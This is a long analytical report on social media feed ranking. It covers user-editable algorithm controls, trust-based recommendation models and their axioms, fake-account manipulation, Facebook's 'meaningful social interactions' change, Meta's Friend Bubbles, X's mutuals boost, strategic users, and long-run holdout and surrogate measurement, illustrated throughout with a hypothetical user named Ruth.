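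Instagram launched Your Algorithm for Reels, its short videos, in December 2025 and extended it to the main feed in June 2026. Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, explains how it works in an essay reproduced by the Civic Tech Field Guide. Instagram's system already represented posts as numerical coordinates, with similar posts close together. Language models can now describe these clusters in words, so users can see and edit the interests the system has inferred. That makes the control easy to use, but it works by topic. Ruth can ask for repair videos, but she has no obvious way to ask for ones that don't waste her time.

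The short limits on Threads suit requests about passing events, such as a basketball game or a series the user hasn't finished, but a request's effects can outlast it. In Technology Magazine's *How Meta's Dear Algo Makes 'Your Algorithm Work For You'*, Connor Hayes, the head of Threads, said that engaging with many of the requested posts should lead the main algorithm to keep showing them. If Ruth asks for posts about an election and spends three days arguing under them, the record of her arguments will remain after her request expires.

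Other platforms have moved in the same direction. *How to train your algorithm* (Leech, January 2026) described a YouTube test that let viewers ask for videos in their own words, and X's plan to let people adjust their feeds by asking its chatbot, Grok. *Don't like your Facebook feed?* (Bell, October 2026) reported that Meta also wanted to know what Facebook users would rather see.

Meta's June announcement gives the number of monthly Threads users but not how many have made a request, and Instagram's page gives no usage figures for Your Algorithm. Social Media Today predicts that people won't use Your Algorithm because they prefer convenience, but it offers no data.

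### Why people leave controls alone

Many people never find the settings, and those who do often forget them. One participant with a simpler version of Compass forgot it was installed, calling it "out of sight, out of mind". On average, people in that group pressed the button to realign their feed less than twice, although their feeds matched their preferences less well than those of people using Compass itself.

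People also give up when they can't see an effect. Another participant didn't know whether their preferences were too vague or whether the system had understood them. Compass users pressed "like" and "dislike" more than the other group did, probably because Compass visibly responded by suggesting a preference. Instagram now labels some posts with the topic that caused them to appear, such as "From Running". These labels should help for the same reason, though they can't show users what the system has left out.

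People may leave the control unused because they are happy with their feeds or because they are unhappy but too busy to act, and low use alone doesn't show which. A platform could learn more by offering the control prominently to a random group and asking everyone, including those who ignored it, whether their feed had been worthwhile.

Borrowing someone else's instructions takes less effort than writing them. On Threads, users can apply another person's Dear Algo request to their own feed by reposting it. Barua and colleagues cite earlier research that found few Bluesky users build custom feeds, but Popowski and colleagues report that some available feeds have tens of thousands of users. A borrowed feed may be a good starting point, but it reflects someone else's judgement until the user revises it.

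### Can users foresee what they will endorse?

MovieLens members were fairly good at predicting how they would rate particular films. Describing what they want from a whole feed is harder, because people have to imagine posts they haven't seen and choose between aims that may conflict.

Users may form their preferences while answering the interviewer's questions. Popowski and colleagues found that participants frequently repeated, or even copied and pasted, the interviewer's suggestions. Different suggestions might therefore have produced a different feed that pleased the same person just as much. Participants also rated the posts in the same session as the interview, so the study doesn't show whether they would have endorsed those posts a week later.

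Instructions can also leave out what matters most to the user. Participants in the Compass trial mostly named topics and rarely mentioned pacing, variety or compulsive use. Ruth regretted how long her evening of comic videos lasted, and no change of topic would have fixed that. She also could not have asked for the sketch that prompted her to write her will, so a feed that only followed her instructions would never have shown it to her.

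A platform could test whether users' instructions predict what they endorse. For two weeks, it could mix posts that fit a user's instructions with posts from the ordinary ranking, without labelling them. A few days after showing each post, it could ask the user whether seeing it had been worthwhile. If the user found the requested posts worthwhile no more often than the others, the platform should help the user revise the instructions rather than apply them more strictly.

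### Giving the job to an AI agent

Compass monitors the feed and corrects it without being asked, which is part of what a personal AI agent might do. An agent could also work on several platforms and rank everything according to one set of wishes. Barua and colleagues suggest that similar tools could filter out advertisements, keep behavioural data from reaching the platform, or let a parent help shape a child's feed.

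This would spare Ruth the work of monitoring her feed, but the agent would still have to learn what she wants. It could ask her, which runs into the articulation gap, or infer her wishes from her behaviour, which is as ambiguous for the agent as it is for the platform. Asking her to confirm each inference would help, but she might agree to a plausible suggestion without much thought.

Checking the agent's work could be harder than checking the platform's, because Ruth would have to consider mistakes by both. If a repair guide never appeared, she wouldn't know whether the platform had failed to offer it or the agent had removed it. The agent would also see much of what she watched, and its maker might have its own reasons to keep her scrolling. But she could replace the agent without leaving the network where her friends are.

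Simulated engagement also sends YouTube signals about videos nobody watched, because Compass plays and likes them in a background tab. This would hardly matter with fifteen users, but with millions it would distort the data YouTube uses to rank videos for everyone else, and creators could gain views without an audience. Inserting and removing videos directly avoids this, but depends on technical access that a platform can withdraw. Compass can act in time only because YouTube loads upcoming videos early and in a readable form. So far, Compass works only on desktop computers.

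Like a platform using a proxy model, an agent should occasionally let through a video it would normally remove and ask Ruth later whether it was worth seeing. If she often says yes, the agent has misunderstood her instructions, or she has changed her mind since giving them.

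## Giving weight to content that comes through trusted relationships

Written instructions cover only what Ruth can describe. Offline, she would often rely on other people's judgment, such as her sister's taste in novels or a neighbour's advice about plumbers. A feed can do something similar by giving weight to who wrote or shared a post. The platform then needs to know whom she trusts, which platforms usually estimate from records of something other than trust.

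### Four relationships that ranking systems confuse

| Relationship | What the platform can observe | Ruth's example |
|---|---|---|
| Following | She chose to receive an account's posts | A politician she dislikes but wants to keep an eye on |
| Interacting | Replies, likes, messages | A stranger she argues with every week |
| Closeness | Nothing directly, so it has to ask or guess | Her sister, who rarely posts |
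| Trust in someone's judgement | Nothing directly, and the answer depends on the subject | Ana, a retired plumber she has met twice |

Ruth would trust Ana over her sister about taps, but her sister over Ana about family matters. A single trust score for each person can't represent this. The platform also can't use such a score to judge whether Ana would recommend good films.

Research on trust-based recommendation starts from the fourth relationship. In *A Model of a Trust-based Recommendation System on a Social Network*, Walter, Battiston and Schweitzer define trust as the expectation that one can rely on another person's recommendations. Their simulated users are experts in only some product categories and ask their contacts about the others. A contact who can't answer passes the question on. Although expertise varies by category, each user keeps one trust value per contact for all categories.

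### Trust along a path

Suppose trust runs from 0 to 1. Ruth trusts Ana at 0.8 on home repairs, and Ana trusts Ben, whom Ruth has never met, at 0.5. Walter and colleagues multiply the values along the path, so Ruth's trust in Ben is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Trust falls quickly as the chain gets longer, and five links of 0.8 give only 0.33.

Researchers disagree about whether trust passes along a chain at all. In network security, it would be reckless to accept an encryption key unchecked because a friend of a friend vouched for it. For recommendations, Walter and colleagues cite earlier empirical work to support passing trust on at a discount. Even so, Ana may be excellent at fixing taps but a poor judge of other plumbers, in which case 0.4 is too high.

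When a second path connects Ruth to Ben, the answer depends on the rule for combining paths. If Ruth also trusts Cara at 0.6 and Cara trusts Ben at 0.9, the second path is worth 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54.

| Rule for combining paths | Ruth's trust in Ben through Ana alone | Through Ana and Cara |
|---|---|---|
| Take the strongest path | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Average the paths | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Average Ana's and Cara's trust in Ben, weighted by Ruth's trust in each | 0.50 | 0.67 |
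| Treat each path as an independent chance that Ben is reliable | 0.40 | 0.72 |

The third rule has an odd result in the first column. With only one contact to average, Ruth's own trust in Ana cancels out, and Ben would get 0.5 even if she trusted Ana at 0.1. Walter, Battiston and Schweitzer (2009), in *Personalised and Dynamic Trust in Social Networks*, point out this loss of information, but they still need to convert trust into shares to keep the values comparable. Their own method counts every path, including ones that loop back on themselves:

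T̃(i, j) = S(i, j) + β Σ S(i, k) T̃(k, j)

S(i, j) is the share of person i's direct trust that goes to person j, and T̃(i, j) is i's trust in j after taking the contacts k into account. The factor β is below 1, so each extra step counts for less. Walter and colleagues find values of about 0.75 to 0.85 reasonable.

They also let trust change with experience. Ruth's trust in Ana rises if she follows Ana's advice and agrees with it afterwards, and falls if she disagrees. This makes trust a record of how useful someone's advice has been, which is much closer to endorsement than a count of messages.

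Distrust is harder to handle. Both models use values from 0 to 1, so a stranger and someone known to be dishonest can both score zero. Negative values would distinguish them. If Cara distrusts Ben at −0.9, the path through her is worth −0.54, and adding Ana's 0.4 leaves Ruth slightly distrustful at −0.14. But on longer paths, two negative values can multiply to a positive one. If Cara distrusts Dan at −0.9 and Dan distrusts Ben at −0.9, the product is +0.81, and Ben gains a recommendation because someone unreliable distrusts him. A safer rule would let distrust lower a person's own score but ignore that person's ratings of others.

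### Five reasonable rules that cannot all hold

In *Trust-Based Recommendation Systems*, Andersen, Borgs and colleagues (2008) asked what conditions any such formula should satisfy, rather than proposing another one. In their model, some people have a yes-or-no opinion of an item and the rest are undecided. Links show who trusts whom. The system gives each undecided person a yes, no or neutral recommendation.

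They listed five requirements, or axioms, and proved that no system can meet them all. Any four can be met together, though some of the systems that do so are useless.

| Axiom | What it requires | A system that meets the other four |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetry | Names don't matter, and yes and no get equal treatment | Always answer yes |
| Positive response | If Ruth's answer is neutral, one more trusted person saying yes makes it yes | Always stay neutral |
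| Independence of irrelevant stuff | Only people Ruth can reach through trust links count, and once people have an opinion, it doesn't matter whom they trust | Count opinions across the whole network, treating some people as voters if their contacts agree |
| Neighbourhood consensus | If everyone an undecided person trusts says yes, counting that person as a yes changes nobody else's answer | Count only Ruth's direct contacts |
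| Transitivity | If Ruth trusts group A more than B, and B more than C, she trusts A more than C | The random walk described below |

Saying Ruth trusts group A more than group B means she would get a yes if everyone in A said yes, everyone in B said no, and nobody else had a view.

The conflict shows up in a small network. Ruth directly trusts nine people: four in group A, three in group B and two in group C. Each member of B also trusts one person Ruth doesn't know, and these three people are also in C.

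1. A says yes and B says no. The members of B have opinions, so whom they trust is irrelevant. Ruth has four yeses against three noes, and trusts A more than B.
2. B says yes and C says no. B's links are again irrelevant, which cuts Ruth off from the three distant members of C. She has three yeses against two noes, and trusts B more than C.
3. A says yes, C says no and B is undecided. Each member of B trusts one person, who says no, so B counts as three more noes. Ruth has four yeses against five noes, and trusts C more than A.

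The preferences form a cycle. Each step looks fair, but B's members give their own opinions in the first two steps and pass on other people's in the third.

Andersen and colleagues replaced transitivity with two other axioms. Under one, a link to an undecided person can be swapped for links to the people that person trusts. Under the other, duplicating all of someone's links makes no difference. The random walk is the only system that satisfies both of these and the first four axioms. In it, a walker starts at Ruth and follows trust links at random until reaching someone with an opinion. Ruth gets a yes if the walker is more likely to end at a yes than at a no.

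Suppose Ruth wants to know whether a tap guide is any good. Cara has tried it and says no. Ana hasn't, but she equally trusts Ben, who says yes, and Dina, who says no. If the walker chooses links in proportion to trust, it goes to Ana 57% of the time and to Cara 43%. Half the walks that reach Ana end at Ben, so the chance of a yes is 29%, and the system advises against the guide.

### What fake accounts can do

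Now suppose Ben is dishonest and wants Ruth to trust a shop he secretly owns. He creates twenty fake accounts, trusts each of them fully and has each of them fully trust the shop. If Ruth reaches Ben only through Ana, each path to the shop has a value of 0.4. The rule that treats paths as independent chances would put her trust in the shop at 0.99996, although every path runs through Ben, whom she trusts at 0.4. Taking the strongest path would leave it at 0.4.

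The random walk also resists this. For the tap guide, fakes can affect only the 29% of walks that reach Ben, and those already counted as a yes because Ben said yes himself. Andersen and colleagues prove that, in general, a group who want a yes can never do better than to vote yes and report their trust honestly. Personalised PageRank, a related method, lacks this protection because its walker carries on past people with opinions and only occasionally restarts at Ruth. If it restarts with probability 0.15 at each step, a visit to Ben lasts one step when he has no links, but Ben and a ring of fakes can hold the walker for an average of 6.7 steps, all of which count as support for a yes.

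No formula helps if real people trust the fake accounts. If Ana accepts friend requests from eight of them and the system treats them like her other contacts, nine of her ten links lead to a yes. The chance of a yes rises from 29% to 51%, and Ruth now gets a recommendation. The protection therefore depends on the quality of the evidence for each link, and a platform that treats an accepted friend request as trust loses much of that protection.

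### Facebook and "meaningful social interactions"

The best-known attempt to rank by relationships is a change Facebook announced in January 2018. Hagey and Horwitz (2021) used internal documents to report on it for the Wall Street Journal in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, said the aim was to strengthen bonds between users and improve their well-being. The change was meant to get people to interact more with friends and family and spend less time passively watching professional content. He expected time on Facebook to fall.

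The documents also show a less public motive. Staff feared that users might eventually leave, because comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017 and people had been writing fewer original posts for years.

Facebook measured success with points, giving 1 for a like, 5 for a reaction emoji, a reshare without text or a reply to an invitation, and 30 for a significant comment, message or reshare. It then multiplied the points according to whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. The accounts differ on one value, the points for saying that you will attend an event, which is 30 in Hagey and Horwitz and 15 in a report carried by KEYT. A reaction emoji had already been worth five likes since 2017, according to The Washington Post's *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*.

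Before any multiplier, a photograph with 100 likes earned 100 points, and a family argument with 20 significant comments earned 600. The system still scored posts by activity, and the relationship only changed how much that activity counted.

KEYT describes an internal Facebook note about experiments in which some posts received a few extra likes or comments. Facebook used the results to predict how many more original posts people would write after getting each kind of feedback, and set the weights accordingly. This is a sensible way to get people posting again, but it doesn't measure whether an interaction meant anything to them.

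By the company's measures, the change partly worked. Time on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but the decline in comments slowed, and tests in August 2018 mostly showed more people using Facebook each day. But in surveys that summer, many users felt that the quality of their feeds had dropped. Company researchers found that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshares. In Poland, one party's social media team estimated that the change had led it to increase its share of negative posts from 50% to 80%.

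One memo reported that content from close connections was more trustworthy than content from distant acquaintances, and that users found it more meaningful. According to Hagey and Horwitz, the other part of the policy, the weight on reshares and comments, outweighed these benefits. This is some evidence for ranking by closeness and against ranking by activity among friends, but Hagey and Horwitz give no figures from the memo.

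Facebook also used a component called "downstream MSI" (meaningful social interactions), which raised a post's rank if people further down a chain of reshares were likely to comment on it or share it again. Multiplying trust along a path instead lowers a post's weight with each reshare, because each one puts more distance between the reader and the person who wrote the post. In April 2019, a Facebook data scientist proposed limiting "deep reshares", where the viewer is neither a friend nor a follower of the original poster. Early tests showed that reducing the downstream component helped limit false content on civic and health topics, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. A memo that April recorded that Zuckerberg would not extend the change more broadly if it materially reduced meaningful social interactions, which made the metric a reason to keep a component that undermined its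 purpose.

Facebook disputed the broader charge. Its spokesman Andy Stone said a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, and that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before platforms like Facebook existed. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that any algorithm risks promoting some objectionable content and that a team worked to reduce the harm. In August 2021, the company said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares when ranking political posts.

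Stone's point is somewhat persuasive, since publishers' and parties' accounts can't show what would have happened without the change. Some publishers and parties also had an interest in complaining. BuzzFeed, whose chief executive protested that the new ranking rewarded divisive posts, lost 13% of its traffic in the first half of 2018. Nieman Lab reported an outside analysis that found divisive topics and angry reactions prominent about fourteen months after the change, but added that such content might have risen anyway. The tests of the downstream component are better evidence, because Facebook changed the ranking and observed the result.

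### Friend Bubbles

In March 2026, Meta described Friend Bubbles, a newer system on Facebook Reels that shows small pictures of friends who have liked or reacted to a video. Tapping a picture opens a private conversation with that friend.

To decide whose reactions matter, Meta first built a model of closeness. It asks randomly selected users whether they feel close to a certain friend in real life, along with questions such as how often the two communicate. The model learns to predict the answer from mutual friends, patterns of interaction, location and other data, much as a proxy model predicts answers about videos. It scores trillions of connections between Facebook friends each week. The survey is a direct attempt to measure closeness, and users can call someone close even if they never reply to that person's posts.

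A second model learns from what people do when they see a bubble, including their likes, comments and reshares. Meta uses close friends' reactions to find candidate videos, then adds a term to the value formula:

P(video engagement | bubble impression)

The new term is the probability that the user will engage with a video after seeing a friend's bubble on it. Closeness to the friend helps decide which videos are considered for ranking, but the new term ranks them by expected engagement.

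By May, the emphasis had moved further away from surveys. According to Meta Tech Podcast (2026), on which two of the engineers discussed the feature, the model "had to move from survey-based friend rankings to real-time interaction signals". The team also found that showing fewer bubbles made the feature work. Meta's March article had called the two models complementary, so Meta may still use the survey to some extent.

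There is a good argument for the move. Ruth may be closest to her sister even if her sister has terrible taste in videos, and the survey model would keep promoting her sister's choices. A model trained on Ruth's responses could learn to stop promoting them. But it would also learn that Ruth always comments when her brother-in-law likes something infuriating, and it could promote his choices as a result. Neither closeness nor engagement is a good measure of how much she trusts either person's judgement. Meta could instead train the second model on whether users later found each friend's liked videos worthwhile.

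Meta reports that videos with bubbles get higher interest scores and more positive ratings in surveys, and that people who see bubbles spend more time watching, mainly in longer sessions. It also says bubbles expose people to a wider range of topics and creators. Reactions such as love or laughter lead to more engagement than likes do, especially comments and private shares.

Meta's article gives no numbers for these results and doesn't say whether they come from randomised tests. Randomisation matters because a close friend has liked any video with a bubble, and the ranking system has predicted that it will do well, so it might have scored higher than other videos even without the bubble. People who see many bubbles probably also have more Facebook friends. Longer sessions are ambiguous for the reasons Kleinberg and colleagues gave. The survey ratings are more relevant to endorsement, but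 they would be much stronger evidence with a comparison group.

### X's boost for mutual followers

X made a simpler change on 13 July 2026, when it began to show people's posts and replies more prominently to their "mutuals" (accounts that follow each other), according to Engadget's *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow* (2026). Nikita Bier, then head of product, said the algorithm had lacked this information, so friends appeared less often in replies, which felt like "a battleground with people you don't recognize". But a May copy of the notes X published with its code already listed mutual-follow data among the system's inputs, so the ranking may have had the data without using it much.

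In August, after leaving that job, Bier gave more detail in a public reply, which 404 Media added to its story. He said X had known that angry replies led people to see more ragebait, and had multiplied the reply prediction by 15 for friends' posts. He claimed that this cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. Nobody outside X has confirmed the figure, and he didn't explain how X measured ragebait.

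The invented formula from the start of the report shows what such a boost does. The new post, Post C, is a quarrel started by a friend and has the same predictions as Post A.

| | Score before | Reply term after the boost | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post A, strangers' quarrel | 1.25 | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| Post B, friend's repair guide | 0.45 | 1.50 | 1.85 |
| Post C, friend's quarrel | 1.25 | 12.00 | 12.45 |

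The guide now ranks above the strangers' quarrel, which supports Bier's account of why the change would help. But the friend's quarrel ranks first. If friends quarrel in public much less than strangers do, the feed will still improve. However, people with many mutuals will also learn that provoking them makes a post rank higher.

These scores don't translate directly into views. Writing about an earlier version of the code, the Knight First Amendment Institute warned that multiplying a post's score by some number doesn't multiply its reach by the same number. *Twitter Thoughts For You* (thezvi, 2026) gives a rough measure of the change from one user's feed. Accounts the writer followed supplied 27% of the For You feed in April and 37% of the first 300 items after the boost. X had changed other things in between, and a single account can't represent the platform. Some users quoted in the piece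 were delighted to see their friends again, while others said their feeds had become almost nothing but mutuals and they missed posts from elsewhere.

Mutual following is also weak evidence of trust. Two people can follow each other for business, out of politeness, or because each wants a larger audience. If mutual followers get more reach, people have a reason to follow thousands of accounts in the hope of being followed back.

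### Is it a good objective?

The strongest argument for giving weight to trusted relationships is that they make people accountable for what they share. Someone who sends Ruth a false rumour may have to face her at dinner, while a stranger loses nothing. Ruth also shares context with people she trusts, so she knows when her brother is joking and can ask Ana whether a guide suits her old taps. To manipulate her through these relationships, a stranger has to win over somebody she trusts first, which is harder than making a post that attracts clicks.

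All three advantages weaken when the platform, rather than a friend, passes content on. If Ana sends Ruth a guide, she has chosen it for her and will hear from Ruth if it goes wrong. If Ana taps "like" on a video and Facebook shows it to Ruth with Ana's profile picture, Ana hasn't recommended it to Ruth and may not know that Ruth saw it. Accountability also doesn't prevent honest mistakes, and a friend's sincere belief in a bad remedy may persuade Ruth more than a stranger's would.

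Giving weight to trusted relationships can also reinforce like-minded circles. Epstein and colleagues found that the accounts people follow tend to share their values, and Epstein told 404 Media that feeds built around values could become echo chambers. Andersen and colleagues describe an extreme form, in which each person's recommendation follows the majority of the people they trust. A group of undecided friends can then all receive a yes because the others did, even though everyone they trust outside the group says no. They propose a "no groupthink" axiom to rule this out, but no system can satisfy it on every network with one-way trust. The random walk avoids this case because it stops only at someone with an opinion of their own. It doesn't check whether those opinions are independent, so it still counts five friends who read the same rumour as five separate opinions.

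The same preference for familiar people tends to reduce discovery, but it doesn't always. Meta says that its bubbles widened the range of topics, which is plausible because friends have hobbies that a user's own history wouldn't suggest. In simulations by Walter and colleagues, people found good products outside their own expertise by asking through the network. How well this worked depended on how many links people had, how much their tastes differed and how thinly knowledge was spread.

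Ruth's neighbour, who has just moved to the country and has two friends on the platform, gets little from these methods. In the random walk, someone with no path to an informed person gets a neutral answer. Meta says it plans to improve the feature for people with few friends, but a system could easily do that by guessing from strangers' behaviour, which would return those users to ordinary engagement ranking. A platform should therefore use relationships as one term among several and check that people with small networks don't get a worse feed.

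### Measuring trusted flow

Facebook counted interactions between friends, but that count also rises when friends quarrel. To measure whether people get good content from those they trust, a platform needs to know whom they trust on a subject and whether the content was worth receiving.

The platform could ask users directly whom they trust on a subject, for example "Whose advice about home repairs would you rely on?" Inferring this from item surveys would take far too long, because Ruth answers too few to cover each friend on each subject. One answer about Ana could apply to every repair guide Ana recommends. The answers would have to stay private, because few people would rate their relatives honestly if the relatives could find out. Users should also be able to change their answers, and the platform could suggest a change when a friend's recommendations keep disappointing.

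To answer the second question, the platform could randomly assign users to three groups. One sees videos that a trusted friend recommended, with the friend's name. Another sees videos chosen in the same way but without the name. The last sees videos with similar predicted engagement that no friend has recommended. A few days later, the platform asks everyone whether the video was worthwhile. If the shares of yes answers were 60%, 55% and 50%, choosing videos that friends recommended would add five percentage points, and showing the friend's name would add another five.

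Some of that second five might be politeness towards the friend, so the platform should also check a sample of the videos for accuracy. If named recommendations get better ratings but are no more accurate, people may be less critical when they see a friend's name. The same experiment could compare videos that friends sent with videos they only liked, and closeness to a friend with trust in that friend's knowledge of the subject. If Ruth finds Ana's repair guides more worthwhile than her sister's, a system that ranks only by closeness would wrongly put her sister's first.

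## Measuring whether a feed builds trust over time

A survey a few days later can show whether one of Ana's recommendations was worth Ruth's time. Finding out whether Ruth has come to rely on the feed itself takes months. Platforms already measure retention over periods that long, but a log of visits looks much the same whatever people's reasons for coming back.

| Why Ruth opens the feed at breakfast | What would make her stop |
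|---|---|
| Trust: she expects it to show her things she can act on | Several bad recommendations |
| Satisfaction: she enjoyed yesterday's videos | A few dull days |
| Habit: she opens it without deciding to | A holiday without her phone |
| Lack of alternatives: her neighbours post street news only there | The neighbours moving elsewhere |

Ruth's trust in a feed is separate from her enjoyment of it. She can enjoy a gossip feed without believing any of it, and she can also rely on a service she never enjoys, such as flood warnings. Trustworthiness isn't in the table because the table lists Ruth's reasons, and trustworthiness is a fact about the feed. If the feed's repair guides are wrong, she may keep trusting them until she tries to fix a burst pipe with one.

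### A feed that users don't have to manage

A user might scroll past an argument she would enjoy because she fears that watching it will fill her feed with more. *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (Cen, Ilyas and Mądry, 2023) calls this strategic behaviour, and defines a trustworthy platform partly as one that gives users no reason to do it.

They model the user and the platform as players in a repeated game. The platform commits to a method of choosing recommendations, then recommends items, observes the responses and updates its picture of the user. A naive user responds to each item in whatever way suits her best at that moment. A strategic user works out what the platform will eventually conclude from her behaviour. She then behaves in the way that gives her the best results in the long run, allowing for the effort of acting against her inclinations. The platform is κ-trustworthy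 for her if

long-run value of behaving strategically ≤ long-run value of behaving naively

long-run value of behaving naively ≥ κ

where κ is a minimum level of benefit.

Suppose Ruth would enjoy 80% of the repair videos on offer and 20% of the quarrels. The platform classifies users as liking repairs, liking quarrels or liking everything. If Ruth watches whatever she enjoys, the platform classifies her as liking everything and shows her equal numbers of each, so she enjoys half her feed. If she ignores every quarrel, even those she would enjoy, she gets only repairs and enjoys 80% of her feed. Unless ignoring quarrels takes a lot of effort, she is better off doing so, and the platform fails the first condition. A platform that could identify which quarrels she likes might meet it.

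The second condition rules out a feed that everybody dislikes. Ruth has no reason to behave strategically towards such a feed, because nothing she does would improve it, but its value to her is too low to meet the condition.

Cen and colleagues give three reasons why users strategize. The platform's categories may not fit them, their moods may change in ways it can't observe, or its algorithm may give a click too much weight. They recommend offering several feeds to choose from and making feedback easy and effective. A more detailed model of users can make things worse, because a trick that users relied on may stop working. Strategic behaviour also misleads the platform when it plans a new algorithm, since users will adapt differently to the new one.

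The definition deliberately leaves out users' perceptions, so it describes one aspect of trustworthiness rather than trust. It also depends on what counts as value. If value means moment-to-moment enjoyment, a feed that satisfies every impulse could meet the definition even if a user regrets the evenings she spent on it. A platform that wants to rank by endorsement would have to define value as what users endorse on reflection.

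In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024), Cen, Ilyas and colleagues used a music player to test for strategic behaviour. They recruited 750 people and analysed data from 657. They told half the participants that they would receive personal recommendations at the end, and the rest that the study was about the general population's tastes. Before the second of two five-minute sessions, they told some people that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, and others that it would give more weight to listening time. The rest received no information about the algorithm.

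In one experiment, a music player chose songs at random, so people's behaviour couldn't affect what they heard next. Even so, participants who were told that likes mattered used the like and dislike buttons 1.9 times as much as those who were told about listening time. Behaviour also differed according to whether people expected recommendations. In a survey afterwards, nearly half said they strategize on real platforms. Some ignore things they like, browse in private mode or keep separate accounts for different moods.

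People who press "like" more often because it counts may be cooperating, so the experiment shows that people adapt to algorithms but doesn't measure distrust. A better sign of distrust would be people holding back from things they want. To measure this, a platform could promise a random group that nothing they do for a week will affect their later recommendations, and keep the promise. A comparison group would see the same selection of posts without the promise. If people with the promise opened 18% of the quarrels they saw and the others opened 12%, the gap of six percentage points would suggest how much people normally hold back.

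The gap would need careful interpretation because people may hold back for different reasons. Some may not want a record of what they watch, and others may be trying to watch less for their own sake. The gap could also shrink over a year because users have given up trying to influence the feed, so a platform should treat a smaller gap as progress only if users also find the feed more worthwhile.

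### Holdouts and what they have found

A holdout is a randomly chosen group of users that a platform keeps on the old system for months to measure the long-run effect of its changes. Holdouts can run much longer than ordinary tests. In *The consumer welfare effects of online ads*, Collis describes using Facebook's holdout group as a nine-year experiment on advertising.

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham et al., 2026) reports what 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities agreed about measuring long-run effects. Typical experiments last between three days and three months. On social media, a ranking change can take about a month to reach half its eventual effect on the number of daily users. If the effect approaches its full size exponentially, a two-week test would capture about 28% of it and a three-month test about 88%.

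Short tests usually lead to the same decision as longer ones. In 200 experiments at Netflix, the decision at two weeks would have matched the decision at two months 95% of the time. The experts considered reversals rare, but named changes to content quality as one of the exceptions. Ranking by endorsement is meant to change content quality, so it may be one of those exceptions.

| Change | Early result | Later result |
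|---|---|---|
| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Time spent fell | Time spent was higher than in the control group after a year |
| Facebook removed some quality terms from the ranking for a random group | Impressions rose by about 0.4% after one month | Overall activity was lower after two years |
| YouTube lowered the ranking of "trashy" or tabloid-style videos | Watch time fell by 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time was higher than in the holdout after three months |

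In the notification test, Facebook sent people only a few notifications, such as those it predicted they would rate five out of five in a survey. According to the analysts' account, quoted in *Analytics at Meta* (2023), use fell at first but slowly recovered, and after a year it was higher than in the control group. The analysts think that people who were interrupted less came back more on their own. Neither Sigerson and colleagues nor the quoted account gives the size of the gain. Instagram later used a model to send notifications only where they were likely to make a difference. Meta (2022) reports that this substantially reduced the number sent with no decline in engagement.

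In an older experiment on Bing, Microsoft's search engine, researchers deliberately made the results less relevant. Users put more effort into refining their searches to complete the same task, but they gradually lost confidence and returned less often. A platform that counted searches as engagement could have mistaken the extra searches for success.

These cases support waiting, but they don't show how often waiting changes a decision. The experts said systematic public evidence is scarce, and they thought published work overstates how often results reverse, because reversals make interesting stories. Platforms also tend to stop tests with very large effects early, so the tests that run for a year aren't typical.

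Even a good holdout has limits. If the platform keeps adding features to the new version, the experiment measures a series of changes rather than one. Short tests also include too many frequent users and miss people who don't visit during the test, who may be the ones whose trust the platform has lost.

### An invented test of retention

Suppose a platform tests a ranking that shows fewer quarrels. Under the old ranking, users spend 30 minutes a day on the feed, and 97% of them remain from one month to the next. Under the new one, they spend 29.4 minutes, and 97.5% remain. If these rates stay constant and people who leave never return, then after m months the average daily use per original user is

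old ranking: 30 × 0.97ᵐ

new ranking: 29.4 × 0.975ᵐ

| Time since the change | Old ranking, minutes per original user | New ranking, minutes per original user |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 30.0 | 29.4 |
| Two weeks | 29.5 | 29.0 |
| Three months | 27.4 | 27.2 |
| Four months | 26.6 | 26.6 |
| Six months | 25.0 | 25.3 |
| One year | 20.8 | 21.7 |

The new ranking is 1.7% behind in a two-week test, catches up late in the fourth month and is about 4% ahead after a year. Its total viewing time since the start takes a little over eight months to catch up. A manager who had to show results within six months could reasonably reject it on either measure at two weeks, or on total viewing time at six months.

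The example assumes that retention improves immediately. If people took a few months to notice that the feed had improved, the new ranking would catch up later. In a two-week test, the platform also can't tell whether someone who has stopped visiting has left for good or gone on holiday.

### Surrogates and how they fail

Few teams can wait a year to decide on each change, so they use surrogates, short-run outcomes that stand in for long-run ones. The simplest is the short-run version of the same measure, such as daily users after two weeks. Participants in the workshop found this hard to improve on.

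A surrogate index combines several early measures. Engineers train a model on past data to predict, for example, six-month retention from behaviour in the first week. They then apply the model to both groups in a new experiment and compare the average predictions.

*Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) sets out the two assumptions behind this method. The surrogacy assumption is that, once the early measures are known, knowing which version a person used provides no further information about the long-run outcome:

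P(Y | S, W) = P(Y | S)

Y is the long-run outcome, S is the index calculated from early measures, and W is the version. The comparability assumption is that early and late outcomes have the same relationship in the new experiment as in the past data.

Suppose that in past data, each extra day people visited in their first week went with six-month retention ten percentage points higher. A new version sends more alerts and increases first-week visits by an average of 0.2 days, so a model fit to that data predicts a gain of two points. But people with more free time both visit more and stay longer, whatever the platform does. If this explains half of the past relationship, the extra visits add only one point. If the alerts also annoy people without affecting their first-week visits, and this lowers retention by three points, the true result is a loss of two points. More past data would reduce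 the random error in the prediction but wouldn't correct either of these biases.

Such errors happen in practice. Researchers compared observational estimates with the results of a 21-month experiment with audio advertising on Pandora, a music service. The estimates were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign. One workshop participant described how a team might learn that engagement on day seven predicts engagement on day 60, then send everyone a notification every seven days. The early measure would rise, but it would no longer predict the later one. A permanent change to ranking is especially hard to assess because it keeps affecting people after the early measurements end.

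The experts preferred surrogates learned from past experiments, which avoid the free-time problem. But learning them requires at least as many long experiments as the index has measures, and few platforms have that many. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing replaces a well-run long experiment.

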